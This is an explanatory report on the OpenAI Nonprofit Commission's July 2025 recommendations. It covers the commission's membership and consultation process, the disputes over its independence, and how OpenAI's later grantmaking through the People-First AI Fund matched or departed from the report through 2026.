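# The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission's July 2025 Report: What It Recommended and What OpenAI Did

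## How the commission was set up and whom it heard

The OpenAI Nonprofit Commission was a temporary panel of outside advisers whose recommendations did not bind OpenAI. OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, appointed it in April 2025 to advise on the future of the charity that oversees its business. The members were the labor leader Dolores Huerta, the media and education executive Monica Lozano, the lawyer and political fundraiser Jack Oliver and the physician and foundation president Robert K. Ross. Daniel Zingale, a former aide to California governors, convened them. Their report to OpenAI's board, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit, 2025), is dated 16 July 2025 and came out the next day. They urged the nonprofit to fund community groups, teach the public about AI, give money away in new ways and guard its independence.

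### OpenAI's nonprofit before the commission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." In *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission*, OpenAI (2024) said it received $137 million in early cash donations, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, a co-founder who later sued OpenAI.

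Advanced AI needed far more computing power than donations could buy, so in 2019 OpenAI's board created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and would receive any profit above a cap on what investors and employees could earn. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within days after nearly all the staff backed him.

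On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to reduce its nonprofit's control. The for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance its shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The new corporation would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business," and the nonprofit would own shares in it and hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. According to Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, OpenAI stood to lose $20 billion of a $40 billion funding round if it did not convert by the end of 2025.

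The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could block the restructuring plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating. According to his statement in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the investigation had lasted a year and a half when the restructuring went through in October 2025, so it was under way the whole time the commission existed.

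OpenAI changed its plan while the commission was at work. In *Evolving OpenAI's structure*, a post of 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the business and also hold a large stake in the new corporation. The board credited talks with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general, and did not cite the commission as a cause. The commissioners had been in place for less than three weeks, so most of their term came after the change.

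### Appointment, members and task

OpenAI announced the commission on 2 April 2025, before naming any members. In that post, *New commission to provide insight as OpenAI builds the world's best-equipped nonprofit*, OpenAI (2025) promised "potentially historic financial resources" for a charity that had reported $23 million in assets for 2023. The commission's job was to help OpenAI's philanthropy understand "the most urgent and intractable problems nonprofits face today."

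OpenAI named the advisers on 15 April in *OpenAI announces nonprofit commission advisors* (OpenAI, 2025), which also described their work in more detail. They would guide the board on "a transparent community engagement process," collect ideas from people working in health, science, education and public services, "including in OpenAI's home state of California," and submit findings within 90 days. They submitted them after 92 days. Their task did not cover who should control OpenAI, although the commissioners later wrote about that as well.

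Most of them had made their careers in California. Huerta, who had just turned 95, co-founded the United Farm Workers union with Cesar Chavez in 1962 and in 2002 started a foundation that trains community organizers. Lozano had run *La Opinión*, the country's largest Spanish-language newspaper, and then the College Futures Foundation, which helps low-income Californians get to college. She also sat on Apple's board (Goldman, *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*, 2025). Ross led The California Endowment, a large health foundation, for more than two decades, and Zingale had been a senior vice president there. Oliver, the exception, was a lawyer with offices in St. Louis and Washington who had co-chaired the ONE Campaign against poverty. The Associated Press described him as a longtime Republican fundraiser (*OpenAI picks labor icon Dolores Huerta and other philanthropy advisers*,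 Click2Houston, 2025). OpenAI's biographies of the five list extensive experience in philanthropy, organizing and state government, but none in AI governance.

It is only partly clear who picked the five commissioners. OpenAI wrote that its board "directed the company to convene a select group of experts," but neither post explains how the company chose them. Awesome Capital's *Sam Altman Quietly Taps Top Democrat Operatives To Help ChatGPT Plot For-Profit* (2025) cites Politico as reporting that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer and head of its political strategy, recruited Zingale. This is a blog's copy of another site's summary, so it deserves little weight by itself. It is, however, consistent with OpenAI's filing of the April announcement under "Global Affairs," Lehane's department.

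Neither OpenAI's announcements nor the commission's report states whether members received a fee or had an expense budget. At least one member's employer used the appointment to promote its business. Oliver leads the government affairs team at the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, and in June BCLP (2025) advertised his seat on the commission as a sign of the "depth and breadth" of its AI practice.

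### How the commission gathered its evidence

Over about three months, the commission sent written requests for input, held seven listening sessions with community groups, and spoke individually with people its members knew or thought relevant. The report labels its quotations with the names of six sessions: the Central Valley, the Inland Empire east of Los Angeles, Southern California, the "Rural North," the San Francisco Foundation and an Interfaith Leadership Council.

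The written requests also went to opponents of the restructuring. A coalition of more than 50 California labor and nonprofit groups had petitioned Bonta on 9 April to step in against it. OpenAI's lawyers told him in a letter of 15 May, *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the commission had contacted every one of these groups. Some evidently answered, since the report's appendix of participants includes LatinoProsperity and the San Francisco Foundation, whose heads, Orson Aguilar and Fred Blackwell, helped lead the coalition.

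The commissioners reported having "unfettered access" to OpenAI's most senior AI researchers. But Zingale told the Associated Press, in a July story carried by Newsday, that the commission decided early on to have no contact with Altman, to protect its independence. Altman seems to have expected some contact, since in his 5 May letter to employees he looked forward to "continued conversation" about the new structure with the commissioners, among others. The report still quotes Altman twice, and he sat on the board that received it.

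The commission said it had reached more than 500 individuals and 100 organizations, and that these institutions "represent over 7 million Americans." Its appendix supports the count of organizations. The list has about 150 entries, and well over 100 remain after removing repeats (Encode, the San Francisco Labor Council and the Inland Empire Community Foundation each appear twice, for instance) and the few professors and officials listed as individuals.

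The 7 million figure counts the people the organizations represent, nearly all of whom will never have heard of the commission. The report does not include the calculation. Presumably most of the total comes from large membership bodies such as the California Labor Federation. The appendix lists both federations and single unions, so the same worker could be counted more than once. The figure for people consulted is 500, and a written submission, an hour in a crowded room and a private talk all seem to count equally toward it.

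Most of the groups listed in the appendix are Californian, and many are local, including food banks, community colleges, clinics and several youth programs around East Palo Alto. Some have ties to the commissioners, among them the Dolores Huerta Foundation, the United Farm Workers, the College Futures Foundation and The California Endowment. The commissioners conceded that AI is "a global force" and explained that they began "where our roots run deepest." That was sensible given that they had three months, but it is a narrow base for advising a charity whose mission covers all of humanity.

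The commission also heard from a few groups that specialize in AI or technology policy. The Alignment Research Center studies how to make advanced AI systems do what people intend, the AI Futures Project forecasts the course of AI, and Encode campaigns for AI safety laws. AI Now and Public Knowledge work on technology policy. The report attributes no quotations to the Alignment Research Center, the AI Futures Project or Encode, so it is hard to know what they told the commission.

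The report includes only about twenty quotations from participants, each a few sentences at most. It does not include full submissions, the questions the commission asked, attendance figures for the sessions, or counts of how many people raised a given point. Readers can occasionally trace a recommendation to a participant's comment. Someone at the Rural North session asked whether part of the money made from people's data could go back to them, and the commission printed the question under its proposal to test an "AI dividend" in a tribal or rural region. More often, the report does not show where an idea came from. The commission introduced a list of changes to ordinary grantmaking, including term limits for grant officers, as ideas it had "heard," but did not say who had suggested them or whether anyone had objected.

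This makes the consultation good evidence that some California community groups have these worries and hopes, but poor evidence of how common they are. The commission does not seem to have selected only flattering views. The Hidden Genius Project, which trains young people of color in technology, was an OpenAI partner according to the company's lawyers, yet the commission printed a warning from the project's leader, Brandon Nicholson: "If we say, we hope they listen, then we've already lost."

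Participants appear to have published little of what they told the commission. The clearest public record comes from Ekō, an international campaign group listed in the report's appendix. On a page headed *Tell the OpenAI Commission*, Ekō asked its supporters to email Zingale, Huerta, Oliver or Lozano, and supplied talking points. The main one was that the commissioners should include "the importance of board oversight over philanthropic activity" in their recommendations. In others, Ekō complained that OpenAI had given no details of how the board could legally enforce the mission, and that Altman could not be trusted. Ekō was asking the commission to go beyond the job OpenAI had given it. The report has a chapter on governance but does not link it to these emails.

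### The dispute over independence and timing

From the start, critics saw the commission as a way to win over California. Aguilar called it "a calculated distraction" from what he saw as the misuse of charitable assets. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that the focus on California nonprofits felt "like a bribe" aimed at the sector that might fight the conversion. Rose Chan Loui, who directs a center on nonprofits at UCLA's law school, had a more legal concern. She thought the commission confirmed that OpenAI meant to turn its nonprofit into "a typical corporate foundation," which might do much good but would still abandon the original purpose. Her colleague Michael Dorff thought the charitable plans were commendable but irrelevant to whether the nonprofit could give up its mission.

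Goldman noted that OpenAI named its high-profile advisers a week after the petition, when it needed Bonta's approval. OpenAI had announced the commission itself on 2 April, a week before the petition, but it already knew about the opposition by then. The same coalition had been pressing Bonta since January, and his office had written to OpenAI about its charitable assets in December.

OpenAI's use of the commission, even more than the dates, makes it hard to maintain that the commission had nothing to do with the fight over the restructuring. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* reported that a company spokesman responded to the petition partly by pointing to the new commission. Five weeks later OpenAI's lawyers also cited the commission in their letter to Bonta, listing each member's credentials. The letter became public because Aguilar passed it to a journalist at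 Obsolete, who reported on it in *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. In it, the lawyers wrote that OpenAI had created the commission and stepped up its contacts with nonprofits to further its mission "especially in the face of such detractors," by which they meant Musk above all.

OpenAI convened the commission, as its directors noted in *Statement from the OpenAI Board of Directors on the Nonprofit Commission Report*, but it does not follow that OpenAI steered what the commissioners wrote. The directors called the commission "independent" in the same statement, and the commissioners wrote in their report that "every engagement was initiated by the Commission, on our terms." Only the company and the commission itself vouch for this independence, but the report's content is some evidence of it. A panel that existed only to help the deal go through would probably not have asked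 for a fair valuation of the nonprofit's assets, or for the two attorneys general to continue their oversight afterward.

Most likely, OpenAI had a political reason to create the commission, and the commissioners then wrote what they thought. They still trusted the company a good deal. They told the board that, after spending much time with OpenAI's people, they believed its commitment to the mission "runs deep."

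The commissioners acknowledged that "some communities expressed skepticism about our process itself" and promised to carry it forward as a form of accountability. They traced the skepticism to long histories of "extractive research and symbolic inclusion," and did not mention the restructuring that OpenAI was then asking California to approve.

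## The risks the report describes and what it asked the nonprofit to fund

The Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit worried mainly that AI would deepen existing social problems, such as economic polarization, falling trust in institutions and wide gaps in who understands the technology. In response, it proposed a very broad program of grants, in which AI safety is a small item.

### The risk of amplification

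The commissioners wrote that the risk from AI "goes beyond misalignment and toward amplification" of extraction, disparity and disconnection. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, defines misalignment as AI behavior "not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent." AI can amplify these harms without being misaligned. A landlord's screening software, for instance, could work as the landlord wants and still shut out the same families that landlords have always turned away, but faster and in more buildings. The damage depends on who uses the software and on whom, so better engineering alone would not prevent it.

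In the same post, OpenAI had already listed two kinds of failure besides misalignment: human misuse, such as censorship and surveillance, and "societal disruption," such as growing inequality. Most of the commission's concerns fall under those two headings. The commissioners also called aligning AI with human values "a generational challenge," but they never discussed how an AI system might undermine human control, which OpenAI gave as an example of misalignment.

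The commissioners did discuss some dangers throughout the report, often in participants' words. They expected AI to widen inequality and displace workers. Helen Torres of the HOPE Nonprofit Leadership Program wanted AI tools to counteract bias, job losses, misinformation and surveillance. James Francis, also quoted in the report, objected to the unpaid use of people's data: "Our stories are being scraped from us and sold back to us." The commissioners also worried about loneliness, especially among the young, and wrote of "algorithmic isolation" and the erosion of community ties.

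The commission's concern about concentrated power extended to OpenAI itself. It warned that if the company went into social media or other content platforms, it would be building "tools of influence and belief," and said the company should design them to counter disinformation and protect the right to dissent.

The commissioners cited no research on any of these dangers and did not estimate how likely or large each would be, so readers cannot tell from the list which danger deserves the most money.

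### Three pillars and ten recommendations

The commission asked the nonprofit to fund three areas. The first is economic opportunity, which covers work, income and free time for people "left behind by the old economy and left adrift by the new one."

The second is AI literacy, by which the commissioners meant the ability to interpret AI and judge its output, not just knowing how to use a chatbot. They described this ability as a civic skill, as essential to democracy as voting or free speech. People who have it can question AI and influence how others use it.

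The third pillar is reforming philanthropy so that communities help decide where the money goes. The commissioners had heard that ordinary foundations leave groups competing for scarce grants and performing "worthiness" for funders. A very rich new foundation run the same way would itself concentrate power.

Near the end of the report, the commissioners turned these ideas into ten recommendations in three groups. In plain words, they are as follows.

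"Anchor the Mission":

1. Adopt a binding charter of people-first values that covers grants, staffing and products.
2. Match investments and ownership to the mission, and value the nonprofit's assets fairly.
3. Keep the board independent, guarantee its funding and affirm the attorneys general's oversight.

"Invest in the People Sector as Infrastructure":

4. Fund community organizing, worker power and the systems of everyday life, such as schools, health care and housing.
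5. Quickly launch an emergency fund for struggling civic groups.
6. Teach people to understand AI and help shape it.
7. Reform grantmaking, with long-term grants, human leadership and term limits for grant officers.

"Operate as a Civic Platform":

8. Combine steady grants with innovation labs, open calls and mission-aligned investment.
9. Keep money and staff ready for rapid response and experiments.
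10. Give communities a lasting say, including ways to dissent.

"People Sector" is the commission's name for community organizing, labor, faith and cultural groups and similar civic networks.

### Where the money would go

In Recommendation 4, which covers most of the spending, the commissioners told the nonprofit to follow ten "strategic priorities" from an earlier chapter, each with examples of what to fund. They called for "private entity investment" in these priorities, a phrase that leaves open whether the charity or OpenAI's business would pay.

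For workers, the commission suggested retraining cooperatives, projects on fairness in hiring algorithms, and AI apprenticeships inside unions and job training centers. It also wanted "redesign," meaning more collective ownership, so that workers would own part of what they produce. The apprenticeships look easiest to carry out, since many unions already train apprentices.

One of the report's economic ideas is an "AI dividend" in a tribal or rural region where automation has displaced labor. The term suggests a regular payment to residents from the wealth AI creates, but the commissioners did not define it. They gave lost jobs as the reason in the example itself, but the priority it illustrates is about paying people for the data and creative work that AI companies use. OpenAI's charity would have to choose between these reasons before deciding who qualified, because a pilot based on job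 losses would pay displaced workers, while one based on data use would pay anyone whose data a company had used.

Under the same priority, the commissioners proposed resident-governed data trusts, in which trustees manage data on behalf of the people it describes. The nonprofit could pay to set one up, but for the trust to return money to residents, a company would have to pay for the data. The commissioners did not ask OpenAI's business to do so.

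Several proposals would use AI in public services. One is a tool to help tenants anticipate the risk of eviction and find legal aid. The commissioners asked that communities help design such tools but set no limits on who could use them, and landlords would also be interested in eviction predictions. In health care, they favored tools for frontline workers and research on young people's mental health. They also mentioned that OpenAI staff and a health system were already working to improve care for everyone diagnosed with hepatitis C. Recommendation 4 adds transportation, water and energy.

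The commission also asked OpenAI's charity to fund people who might oppose the company. It wanted "sustained investment in public-interest AI advocacy" so that civil society could "shape, contest, and co-govern" the use of AI. Other grants would support local organizing networks that gather public views on AI and technology fellows in local government. Few corporate foundations fund their company's potential critics, so these grants would be a good test of the nonprofit's independence.

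Recommendation 6 proposes grants to carry out the literacy pillar. Teachers, artists, organizers and clergy would help develop the materials, and schools, libraries and congregations would use them. The commissioners insisted that the materials be translated into the languages people speak at home. They considered OpenAI's partnership with the American Federation of Teachers, a union, a good place to start because teachers have a say in how the tools work.

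A literacy program that OpenAI pays for could easily turn into marketing. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring whose members include a former OpenAI employee, raised a similar concern about job training. It warned in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the charity might favor programs that teach people to use ChatGPT, which would help the business. The commission's best safeguard against this is its insistence on a "right to critique" alongside the right to benefit, but it suggested no rule to enforce the right to critique.

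The commissioners proposed spending much of the money on things other than AI, including grants for art cooperatives, local museums, youth storytelling, "influencer cohorts" and positive role models for young men. Huerta told her colleagues that community music and theater can heal fear and division. Hugo Morales of Radio Bilingüe, a Spanish-language public radio network, suggested using AI to help young people learn their native languages. Zingale explained to the Associated Press, in the story carried by Newsday, that OpenAI should spend some of its resources on "human to human activities."

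For the same reason, the commissioners proposed creating offline meeting places and making parks and other commons "AI-free spaces." They did not explain what would make a park AI-free when most visitors carry phones. The last priority they listed is the environment, with grants for low-energy algorithms, open-source tools for adapting to climate change, and groups that study AI's ecological harm.

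### The emergency fund

Recommendation 5, an emergency fund, is the most urgent of the ten. The commissioners wrote that over the previous year communities had lost philanthropic support for youth organizing, local media, housing and labor partnerships, among other things. They did not name the funders who had pulled out or add up the losses. The fund would keep the affected groups operating while the nonprofit built its longer-term programs, and the commissioners stressed that it was not a substitute for those programs.

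They listed four possible uses:

- local organizations that communities trust;
- organizers who had lost their funding;
- quick responses to new harms or disinformation;
- community health, climate work and "critical scientific innovation."

The last item is so broad that almost any laboratory or clinic could apply. Very little on the list concerns AI. The case for the fund is that civil society must survive to have any say over the technology.

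The commissioners wanted OpenAI to launch the fund "swiftly" and avoid slow grant cycles, opaque reviews and excessive caution. They set no deadline for opening the fund or answering applicants. They also wanted community partners to help design it, but did not discuss how to reconcile the time that takes with a swift launch. OpenAI responded with the $50 million People-First AI Fund.

### Safety as one priority in ten

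Priority 7, "Embed Safety as a Civic Standard," takes up about 120 words of a 35-page report. The commissioners asked the nonprofit to pay for independent safety research and for adversarial testing, in which trusted outsiders deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They also wanted companies to be more open about how they evaluate and release their tools. As an example, they suggested civil-society testing hubs, or partnerships with ethicists, labor groups and human rights groups. Such testers might notice harms that engineers miss, such as a hiring tool that treats older workers badly. Dangerous technical abilities would be harder for them to find, and they would need access to OpenAI's models, which the commissioners did not request. The word "safety" does not appear in the ten recommendations, though recommendation 4, which sums up the priorities for the board, mentions "ethical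 deployment." OpenAI later announced, in an update on the nonprofit's work, that the charity would take up part of the idea. Now called the OpenAI Foundation, it would support independent testing and fund basic safety research.

### No amounts, ranking or targets

The report contains no dollar figures and no guidance on dividing up the money, so a board member who wanted to carry out this program would not know how much to spend. The commissioners had a partial excuse, because OpenAI had not yet announced how large a stake the nonprofit would hold in the new corporation. But they could have proposed percentages, or a minimum share of the nonprofit's assets to give away each year. The stake turned out to be worth about $130 billion, according to Not For Private Gain.

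The commissioners did not rank their proposals. They numbered the priorities but presented them as parts of one "architecture," so a digital studio for young storytellers has the same standing as independent safety research. Only the emergency fund has a clear claim to come first, because the cover letter suggests that the board "could start" there.

The commissioners also often worded their recommendations as options. The chapter of recommendations is subtitled "What May Happen Now to Honor the Charter and the People," and the lists of grants are mostly things the nonprofit "could" or "can" do. Where the commissioners wrote "must," they were often describing an attitude, as when they wrote that the emergency fund "must reject the inertia of slow-moving grant cycles."

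The commissioners did propose a progress check after a year. One suggested question was whether "capital flowed to civic infrastructure," but they set no amount, so a single grant to a community group would justify a yes. The dividend, the data trusts and the testing hubs are specific enough for an outsider to check, but the commissioners offered them only as examples. OpenAI could ignore all three and still truthfully say it had followed recommendation 4.

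### The objection about the charity's purpose

When OpenAI announced the commission, Chan Loui of UCLA objected that ordinary grantmaking would abandon the charity's original purpose. She made the legal argument in an article for the website ProMarket, quoting the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, which makes OpenAI's mission the charity's legal purpose and names AI research as one way to pursue it. To change its purpose, a charity must persuade a court that the old purpose has become unlawful, impossible, impracticable or wasteful, and the new one must be as close to the old as possible.

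Chan Loui and her UCLA colleague Jill Horwitz had applied this test to OpenAI's first restructuring plan in February 2025, two months before the commission existed. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification* (2025), they wrote that grants for health care, education and science "don't have much to do with the specific goal" of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity. They thought that if the nonprofit lost control of the business, it should monitor AI companies and report on them. Of the commission's recommendations, Priority 7 is the closest to this proposal.

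The commissioners' best reply is based on the word "all" in "benefits all of humanity." In their cover letter they pointed out that "all" too often ends up meaning "some," and later they wrote, "All means all - no exceptions, no exclusions, no one left out." On this reading, OpenAI fails its mission if its AI does nothing dangerous but makes a few people rich and puts many out of work. Retraining, literacy and a share in the profits are then part of the charity's purpose.

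The certificate of incorporation gives this reply some legal support, although the commissioners did not cite it. Chan Loui noted that the certificate also allows the nonprofit to study AI's effects on society and to support "related educational, economic, and safety policy research and initiatives." AI literacy and a trial of the dividend fit that wording quite well. Museums, community theater and emergency grants to clinics are much harder to fit because their connection to AI is loose.

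Chan Loui had thought that a charity with a general purpose could plausibly claim to still benefit humanity through its grants, but this charity's main activity was overseeing how OpenAI develops AI. Her objection became much weaker in May, when OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in control. In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode that month, *Did OpenAI give up, or is this just a new trap?*, she said grants were acceptable "on top of" the core purpose, provided the nonprofit still made sure the work was done "well and safely."

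The grants the commission recommended do not conflict with the charity's purpose as long as oversight of the business comes first. But a board with many appealing causes to fund may give less attention to that oversight, which no other charity can provide. The commissioners did little to prevent this, and they wrote far more about the causes than about oversight.

### The quotations from the "OpenAI Charter"

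The commissioners supported their case with quotations from an "OpenAI Charter," citing page numbers as high as 18 for five of them. The Charter that OpenAI adopted in 2018 is a short web page without page numbers. Only one of the five quotations comes from it, and that one is a shortened version of the promise to avoid uses of AI that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power."

The other four come from the safety post of early 2025. Three match its wording, including the one most useful to the commission, that "broad bounds set by society" should determine how AI behaves. The commissioners reworded the fourth, about transforming everyone's lives. The post was online by 5 March 2025, when the blogger Reece (2025) quoted it. The commissioners may have worked from a packet that combined several OpenAI documents under one set of page numbers, but they did not explain the citations.

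The commissioners attributed to the Charter a mandate that AI's benefits be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible," but those words come from the nonprofit's tax filings. Gioino (2026) compared the filings year by year in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. The phrase was still in the filing for 2023, but OpenAI dropped it from the filing for 2024, which came out four months after the commission's report.

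By citing OpenAI's safety post as its Charter, the commissioners made OpenAI's support for public input look like a firmer commitment than it was. OpenAI called the post "a current snapshot" of its thinking and can revise it whenever it likes, whereas the attorneys general later required the new corporation to adopt the Charter. The commissioners' reply to the UCLA scholars still holds, since the real Charter does contain the mission to benefit "all of humanity" and a promise of "broadly distributed benefits."

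## How OpenAI responded: the board's statement and the grants

OpenAI's board published the commission's report on 17 July 2025 without adopting any of its recommendations. In a three-paragraph statement, the directors thanked the commissioners and the community leaders who had spoken to them, and called their contributions "valuable input" into how the nonprofit could fulfill its mission. They promised to keep "listening, learning, and building" with people on the front lines. They did not mention any of the ten recommendations or set a date for deciding on them.

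The next day, OpenAI announced an initial $50 million for nonprofits and community groups. In *A $50 million fund to build with communities*, it wrote that it was "answering the call from the Commission" for immediate, direct support. The commissioners had called for an emergency fund to keep struggling civic groups going, whether or not those groups had any interest in AI. OpenAI put more emphasis on AI, saying its fund would help groups by "leveraging AI's transformative potential" in education, economic opportunity, community organizing and health care. It also credited its Nonprofit Jam, an event that week at which 1,000 nonprofit leaders in ten US locations had worked with AI.

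### How the commission wanted the money given

Besides recommending causes, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit gave advice on method, mostly in recommendations 7, 8 and 9. Under recommendation 7, the nonprofit would make long-term commitments based on trust. Grantees would not have to copy a funder's language or metrics to get support, and the nonprofit would reward them for cooperating with each other. Its executives would always be human, and its grant officers would serve limited terms and spend time working in community groups.

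Recommendation 8 combines steady "anchor" grants to trusted organizations with open calls, innovation labs and mission-aligned investment. Mission-aligned investment means putting the nonprofit's endowment into ventures that serve its purpose, such as community-owned data systems, even if they earn less. Under recommendation 9, the nonprofit would keep money and staff in reserve for sudden events such as a viral disinformation campaign.

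The commissioners also proposed regional hubs, made up of community foundations and other local institutions, that would help design the funding priorities for their areas. This proposal would give away more power than anything in recommendations 7 to 9, but it is not in the numbered list. In their cover letter, the commissioners also suggested a "Philanthropy Corps" of OpenAI researchers and others who would bring AI know-how to people in the field.

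### The first round of the People-First AI Fund

OpenAI took 52 days to turn its July promise into a call for applications. OpenAI's *A People-First AI Fund* (2025), dated 8 September, gave groups until 8 October to apply and promised to distribute the grants by the end of the year. It invited work in three areas:

- AI literacy and public understanding, such as training teachers, faith leaders or artists to explain AI;
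- community innovation, in which residents help design how clinics, schools or libraries use AI;
- economic opportunity, such as job preparation, tools for caregivers and local businesses, and cooperatives.

Much of this is close to the commission's own program. The report also mentions the faith leaders, artists and cooperatives, and the idea of designing tools with the people who will use them. Community organizing, which OpenAI had listed in July, was no longer a separate area. An organizing group could still apply, but it had to present its work as something else. There was also no area for the public-interest advocacy on AI that the commissioners had wanted to fund.

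As the commissioners wanted, OpenAI made the grants unrestricted and did not require applicants to have any experience with AI. Recipients could spend the money on rent or salaries as well as software.

OpenAI limited the grants to US public charities with annual budgets under $10 million and said it would "primarily consider" those with more than $500,000. It excluded fiscally sponsored projects, which have no charitable status of their own and operate under another charity's. New organizing groups often start this way, and the commissioners had wanted the emergency fund to reach organizers who had lost their funding. Two days after opening applications, OpenAI added that it would not consider programs or centers inside larger institutions. It also told applicants that it could not discuss individual proposals with them.

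OpenAI also refused to fund organizations that would pass the money on to other groups. This ruled out the simplest version of the regional hubs, because community foundations mostly make grants to other groups. Michelle Decker of the Inland Empire Community Foundation had told the commission that with flexible, ongoing resources "we could create something magical out the gate." Under the 2025 rules, her foundation could not have used a grant to fund smaller groups in its region.

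Nearly 3,000 organizations applied to the fund. On 3 December the nonprofit, by then renamed the OpenAI Foundation, announced $40.5 million for 208 of them, or about 7 percent. The recipients included journalism organizations and dance companies, and few were dedicated to technology, the Associated Press (2025) reported. The fund was therefore broader in practice than OpenAI's talk of "leveraging AI" had suggested, and closer to the commission's wish to support civic life in general.

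However, the awards came 138 days after OpenAI announced the fund. Despite the commissioners' plea for speed, the grant cycle was fairly ordinary, with a month for applications and eight weeks for review. OpenAI met its own deadline, but a youth program that lost its main funder in spring 2025 would have had to survive until December to receive a grant.

### The remaining $9.5 million

The Foundation gave out the rest of the first $50 million in spring 2026, without an open call. The Associated Press reported that these grants would follow the recommendations of OpenAI's board.

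Five of the six recipients named in the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* work in health. Dollar For helps patients get hospital bills forgiven, Every Cure looks for new uses for existing drugs, and CareMessage texts health information to low-income patients. OCHIN helps rural and community clinics adopt digital tools. The Manton Center at Boston Children's Hospital is building an AI assistant for diagnosing rare diseases. The sixth, the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, will train local reporters to use AI.

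These are respectable choices, and the commissioners had included community health and scientific innovation among the emergency fund's possible uses. But the Manton Center is inside a large hospital, and OpenAI had told applicants in September that it would not consider such centers. The six grantees also received far more on average than the groups that had competed in the open call.

| Grants | Announced | Total | Groups | Average | Route |
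|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 | about $195,000 | Open call |
| Second wave | Spring 2026 | $9.5 million | 6 | about $1.6 million | Board's recommendations |
| 2026 round | October 2026 | $50 million | 163 | about $307,000 | Open call |

For a group with a $1 million budget, $195,000 is about a fifth of a year's spending, enough to keep several staff members for a year but not to plan much beyond that.

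### The 2026 round

The OpenAI Foundation put another $50 million into the fund in 2026 and changed the fund's priorities. The Foundation's *Committing to communities*, which opened applications on 15 June, listed three areas, which were community support services, arts and culture, and local journalism. Literacy remained a theme within them, but economic opportunity, the first of the commission's three pillars, was no longer an area.

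Some of the new grants match the report closely. The commissioners had suggested tools to help tenants deal with eviction, and one grantee, JustFix in New York, is exploring AI tools that help renters understand rent records and navigate eviction. Renters, organizers and legal aid groups are shaping the work. The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists JustFix among 163 recipients in 35 states and Washington, D.C., along with the Nashville Jazz Workshop and the Library Foundation of Los Angeles.

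The Foundation also let grantees use any company's AI tools, or none, which partly addresses the worry that OpenAI's charity would promote ChatGPT. But applicants had to show "genuine interest" in exploring AI, so a food bank with no interest in it would have struggled to compete, even if it badly needed the money.

Community foundations and some other regranting organizations, which the previous year's rule had excluded, could now apply. The Foundation explained that they reach grassroots efforts that have trouble getting money from large funders, which was also a good reason to include them the year before. It did not offer them unrestricted grants, though, and any money they passed on had to fit the fund's three areas. The commissioners had wanted regional hubs to help choose the priorities, but under these terms a community foundation can choose only the recipients.

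The second round took 108 days from the opening of applications to the announcement of the winners, compared with 86 for the first round in 2025.

### Who chose the grantees, and for how long

It is not clear who chose the 208 groups in the first wave. OpenAI told the Associated Press that a group of advisers had reviewed the application process, which does not necessarily mean they chose the recipients. The September call did not name any reviewers or explain how they would score applications. By January 2026, other nonprofits and foundations were raising concerns about the Foundation's independence and accountability, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

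The fund has so far awarded grants through a yearly competition, which is hard to reconcile with the long-term commitments in recommendation 7. The 2025 call did not offer multi-year grants, and only a "small number" of the 2026 recipients had received money before. Most of the first 208 groups therefore did not get a second grant in the next round.

There is little sign that OpenAI adopted the other parts of recommendations 7 to 9. In March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs the OpenAI Foundation's board, published a plan that introduced the first senior staff. He did not mention term limits, rotation into community groups, a rule that executives be human, or a reserve for rapid response. The closest match to the Philanthropy Corps is a program to help nonprofits use AI, led by Anna Makanju, a former OpenAI vice president.

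### A large fortune in shares

The New York Times reported on 1 December 2026 on the Foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. As quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the filing valued the Foundation's stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, more than the assets of any other American charity. The Foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year, or about 25 cents for every $1,000 of its year-end assets. Nearly all of the grant money came from the first wave of the People-First AI Fund.

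The percentage makes the Foundation look less generous than it was, because it began 2025 with only about $14 million on hand and acquired the stake in late October, two months before the valuation date. The stake consists of about $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. To spend that wealth, the Foundation has to sell shares, borrow against them or get cash from the company. Selling is harder while the shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Inside Philanthropy reported that OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to go public but had not decided when.

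The same problem affects mission-aligned investment. The commissioners imagined an endowment that managers could move into community-owned data systems and similar ventures. Almost all of the Foundation's endowment is a stake in one AI company, so the Foundation has little to invest until it sells some of it.

The nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, after the for-profit business took over most of the work, according to Fortune (2026). The nonprofit has since grown quickly, and its 2025 grants totaled more than five times the $7.6 million OpenAI reported in its tax filing for 2024.

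No law requires the Foundation to give away a fixed share of its wealth. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 percent of their assets a year, which would be more than $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. Aprill's *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* explains that the Foundation is exempt because it still qualifies as a public charity. The commission's failure to propose a minimum payout matters more because nothing else sets one.

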